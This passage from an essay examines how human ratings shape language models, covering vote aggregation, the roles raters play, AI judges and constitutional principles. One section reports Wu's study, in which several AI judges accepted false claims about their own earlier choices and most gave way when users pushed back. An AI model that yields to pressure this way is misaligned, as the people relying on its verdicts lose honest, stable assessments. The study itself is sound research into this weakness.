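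Bai and colleagues also tested their reward models on comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written for earlier work, which they describe as an independent standard. The best model chose the intended answer 86% of the time. It failed badly on a few pairs in which one answer admitted ignorance and the other was polished but misleading. In the worst case, it gave a much higher score to an explanation of American presidential elections that got the number of electors wrong. The test was independent of the raters but not of Anthropic. The company's judgment had played little part in choosing the raters, but it determined which answers counted as correct in this test.

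### How to combine the answers

Combining several raters' judgments into one verdict makes sense when the judgments are evidence about a fact. If each of five raters independently has a 70% chance of being right about whether an answer quotes a song's chorus accurately, the majority is right about 84% of the time. The gain disappears if they all rely on the same faulty lyrics site.

When the question is what a community thinks, the split in votes is the result. A developer who enters all ten votes on the chorus, seven for B and three for A, gets a score gap of 0.85. If she enters only the majority's choice, the data contain no votes for A, and training will push the two scores as far apart as the network allows. In practice there may be no split to record, because OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons. The reward model then combines votes across similar pairs, using a rule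 close to a Borda count.

Anthropic dropped the comparisons in which raters reported the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. This is sensible if weak preferences are mostly guesses about a fact. It is harder to defend if raters are voting, because a hesitant voter's vote should still count.

Coyne treats majority rule as the natural starting point for the authority role, especially when people vote on many issues and the losers on one can win on another. If the same 60% wins every time, the other 40% has much less reason to accept the result. Ouyang and colleagues raise a related worry and suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text mainly affects that group. This suggestion would be strange if raters only extended the designers' preferences.

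Coyne gives jury learning as one example of authority. This 2022 method predicts how each rater would judge an item and lets a developer specify which groups decide and in what proportions. But whoever chooses the jury holds much of the power. Under Coyne's conditions, jurors have authority only if they are selected to be representative and the developer has agreed to follow their judgments.

### Roles that conflict

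Coyne argues that a developer can't combine extension with authority, because raters who answer to the designers can't also bind them. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, since a rater can't aim at both the designers' opinion and the truth when the two differ. He allows an exception when the designers want to follow some other standard, such as the community's view of what is offensive. Evidence and authority combine more easily. For example, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get things right and because jurors are chosen at random.

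Coyne describes three ways that mixing roles can make a project go wrong. One is self-defeat, in which one part of the process undermines another, as when a developer recruits people for their varied experience of harm and then averages out their differences. Coyne finds minor cases at both companies, but his evidence is weak. He says that Anthropic diluted its raters' judgment by discussing hard cases with them on Slack. According to Bai and colleagues, the channel was for ensuring fair pay and letting workers report problems. OpenAI, not Anthropic, answered questions about difficult cases in a chat room. Anthropic's instruction to raters that "lying isn't helpful" is a better example, because it settled part of a question that the company had otherwise left to them.

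Coyne also criticizes OpenAI for testing how well contractors could identify speech that different groups would find sensitive, which he considers out of place in an extension project. But OpenAI said it wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, so the test seems to fall under the exception he allows for designers who want to follow someone else's standard.

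Fragmentation occurs when raters have to guess their role because the instructions are vague, so the data mix company policy, personal opinion and guesses about other people. Coyne's example is OpenAI's request that raters ensure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The phrase comes from the instructions for the final evaluations, which also define each word and give examples, so raters had much more guidance than the quoted words alone. For borderline cases, though, OpenAI asks raters which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Coyne's criticism does apply here, because raters have to consult their own wishes after reading a page of OpenAI's definitions.

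Misattribution occurs when a company's public account of its ratings doesn't match what it does. A company might announce that ordinary people decide how its chatbot behaves, while screening out raters who disagree with its staff. If the chatbot then causes harm, the raters seem partly to blame, although the company kept control.

Coyne recommends collecting ratings separately for each quality and choosing a role for the ratings that suits it. He would let designers settle matters of style, ask raters about community standards for offensiveness, and use ratings as evidence for facts such as the right dose of a medicine, where pharmacists would be better raters than the general public. He would give a representative group authority over political controversies, including whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American election or refuse to answer. A drawback of the authority role is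 that the group could legitimately vote to withhold a plain fact. Coyne leaves open how to weigh the qualities against each other. He suggests asking which of the three roles should govern the weighing, so the developer still has to choose among them.

### AI judges in place of raters

Replacing human raters with a language model avoids the cost of human ratings and may make the ratings more uniform. Wu tested whether fifteen models from eight providers would stand by their own choices. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. In the next message, Wu calmly told the model that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine of the models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

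Wu then repeated the test but had the models give only the letter of their choice, without an explanation. Four of the fifteen became significantly more likely to accept the false account. DeepSeek-R1 went from 1.5% to 51.7%, although the letter it had chosen was still in the conversation. Wu concludes that the models detect the switch by matching text and don't monitor their own judgments. This may be true of those four, but six models detected nearly every switch whether or not they had given an explanation.

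The models were far worse at resisting disagreement. In another version, the message described the model's choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Across the thirteen models for which Wu had clean data, the median rate of giving way was 91.4%.

The result matters most where judges discuss answers with people or with each other, because a developer who asks a judge for only one verdict never puts the judge under this kind of pressure. Changing a verdict isn't always a mistake when the two answers are close. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Wu didn't test whether their verdicts matched what people wanted.

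On the measurement view, an AI judge is a second measuring instrument, which developers need to calibrate against human ratings or later outcomes. On the report view, it can predict how people would respond, but its verdict isn't a person's response. It can extend the designers' judgment if they tell it what to look for. It has little claim to authority, because it isn't a member of the public and nobody chose it to represent one.

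### Written principles

Developers can also write down what they want and have a model apply it. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges answers against a list of principles, and its judgments replace many of the choices that raters would otherwise make. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. A rule such as "quote offensive words accurately when the user asks for a quotation" would settle the case of the chorus without asking raters to choose.

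Somebody still has to choose the rule, and the developer faces the same four decisions about that choice. If the designers write it, they extend their own judgment to cases they will never see. Coyne points out that applying a rule takes further judgment, since the model has to decide what counts as an offensive word or a request for a quotation. He thinks the model relies on what it learned from its training text about how people use such words, which makes its judgment a kind of evidence. Writing a rule and applying it are separate jobs, so the two roles conflict less here than they would for a single rater. He adds that the training text might in some sense bring authority too, but this is hard to accept because nobody chose its authors to represent the public.

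In a variation called collective constitutional AI, a representative outside group chooses the principles. OpenAI surveyed the public about its Model Spec in 2025. Members of the public have authority in an exercise like this only if the company cannot decline their suggestions. Otherwise, they are consulted for evidence, and the company remains responsible for the rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further than consultation, proposing that affected people should negotiate an assistant's standards.

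People's views about rules may be no better evidence of what they want than their ratings. Rules let people give reasons and think about cases together, and critics can quote a published rule back at the company. But a question about a general rule is more like Converse's survey questions than a choice between two concrete answers is, so it may draw more replies from people without settled opinions. A company could reduce that risk by showing people examples of each rule's results.

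Rules and ratings can also contradict each other. In inverse constitutional AI, a language model extracts principles that would explain a set of ratings. Suppose raters nearly always choose responses that replace slurs in quotations with asterisks, and the model proposes the rule "hide slurs, even in quotations". When the company shows the raters this rule, most of them reject it and say that a chatbot should quote people accurately. On the measurement view, either their ratings or their rejection of the rule misrepresents what they want, and the company should look for evidence of which one does. On the report view, the raters have answered two different questions, and the company has to decide which answer the chatbot should follow.
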